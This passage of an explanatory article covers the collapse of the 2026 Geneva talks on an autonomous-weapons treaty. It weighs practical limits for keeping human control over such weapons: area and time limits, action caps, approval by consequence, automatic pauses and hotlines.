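RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that Russia, the United States and Israel considered the demands premature and excessive. It also reports that diplomats accused Russia of deliberately delaying the talks but said the American delegation was looking for a statement everyone could accept. The American delegation said that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, but it still opposed a binding mandate. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots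 Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that Washington proposed five years of negotiations.

States with advanced weapons were on both sides of the division. China and Ukraine were among the states that supported a new protocol or were ready to. Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye preferred a non-binding agreement. The reports differ on France, which may have sought a mixture of binding and non-binding rules.

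The Red Cross wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly, and restrict the rest. It said the conference had missed an opportunity, and pointed out that 163 states in a United Nations committee had called for negotiations a month earlier.

Earlier, in the last hours of the expert group's September session, diplomats from the two main opponents, the United States and Russia, removed a provision that people must check AI-selected targets before a strike, according to a Washington Post report relayed by RTVI. They also removed requirements that the weapons be "predictable" and "reliable". The first deletion matches existing US policy, which had no such rule on checking targets. The other deletions are more surprising, because US Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to work as expected. The United States may object more to an international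 body applying the standard than to the standard itself.

### Limits that could work in practice

A rule that demands human control doesn't say how to keep it when machines are numerous and fast. Armed forces can also limit how machines operate:

| Limit | What it restrains | Does it answer cost or speed? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area and time limits | Where and how long a weapon searches | Speed | An army can use many small areas at once |
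| Caps on actions per hour | The number of attacks | Cost | An enemy may act faster than the cap allows |
| Approval by consequence | Which actions a machine takes alone | Both | Someone may class serious actions as minor |
| Automatic pauses | How long machines exchange fire | Speed | The enemy may keep firing |
| Hotlines | Escalation after an incident | Speed | The other side may not answer or believe the caller |

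The first four are hard to verify because they can exist entirely in software. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they can't tell by looking at a drone whether it will search for ten minutes or ten hours. An army could also show them one version of the software and load another the next day.

**Area and time limits** let a commander decide carefully before the weapon has to act. Suppose six civilian lorries an hour pass along a road, and the software mistakes one in a hundred for a military truck. The chance that the weapon attacks a civilian lorry is about 1% in a ten-minute search and about 76% in a 24-hour search. The American directive already requires such limits, which shows that a large military finds them workable, though nobody has published figures on how many mistakes they prevent. The limits don't reduce the number of weapons, so an army with cheap drones could cover a whole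 province with small search areas, and would have a reason to do so if its enemy hid just outside the existing ones.

**Caps on actions per hour** would keep a backlog from shortening human reviews. If 20 reviewers need five minutes for each target, they can check 240 an hour, so the cap would be 240. The American corps that wanted to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour with 20 people would have to add reviewers or accept fewer strikes. The evidence for caps is indirect, because it comes from what happens to reviewers when they have too little time. We know of no test of a cap in combat. A cap would be dangerous for air defence, because an enemy could send more drones than the cap allowed. For planned strikes, the temptation is to raise the cap whenever the enemy seems to be attacking faster.

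**Approval by consequence** lets machines take minor, reversible actions and reserves serious ones for people. Companies already protect their networks this way, which is good evidence that it can work at high volume. Armies have used similar rules. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting at the Pentagon during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, has said that strikes expected to kill more than 30 civilians needed the defence secretary's approval. Such a rule doesn't limit the total harm. A hundred strikes that each kill five civilians would kill 500 people without any of them needing that approval. The rule also depends on honest estimates of the consequences, and a commander under pressure may prefer software that produces low estimates. Planting false recommendations could reveal whether reviewers notice them, but it can't correct a limit that is too high.

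**Automatic pauses** give people time to find out what happened. The best evidence is the trading halt of 2010, although there is no exchange that can halt two armies. Each side must decide whether to tell the other about its pauses, because an enemy that knows about them can time an attack to coincide with one, while an enemy that doesn't may mistake the silence for preparation. Pauses are therefore easier to accept for retaliation than for defence. A patrol boat's software could keep shooting down missiles but wait for an officer's approval before firing at the ship that launched them.

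Hotlines give governments a chance to explain an incident before it escalates. During the Cuban missile crisis, a long message from Khrushchev took nearly twelve hours to reach Kennedy in full, and the American and Soviet governments set up a direct link the following year. When Israel attacked the American ship Liberty during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow why American aircraft were flying towards the ship. This is evidence that hotlines help in a crisis, though nobody knows what the Soviet leaders would have done without the message.

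A telephone call can't interrupt machines that exchange fire every second, so a hotline works best after a pause has stopped them. Presidents also can't call each other about every $400 drone that crosses a border. Local commanders would need their own channels for minor incidents, while the new US–China channel for AI incidents could deal with serious ones. Both channels depend on people at the other end having the authority to stop their own machines.
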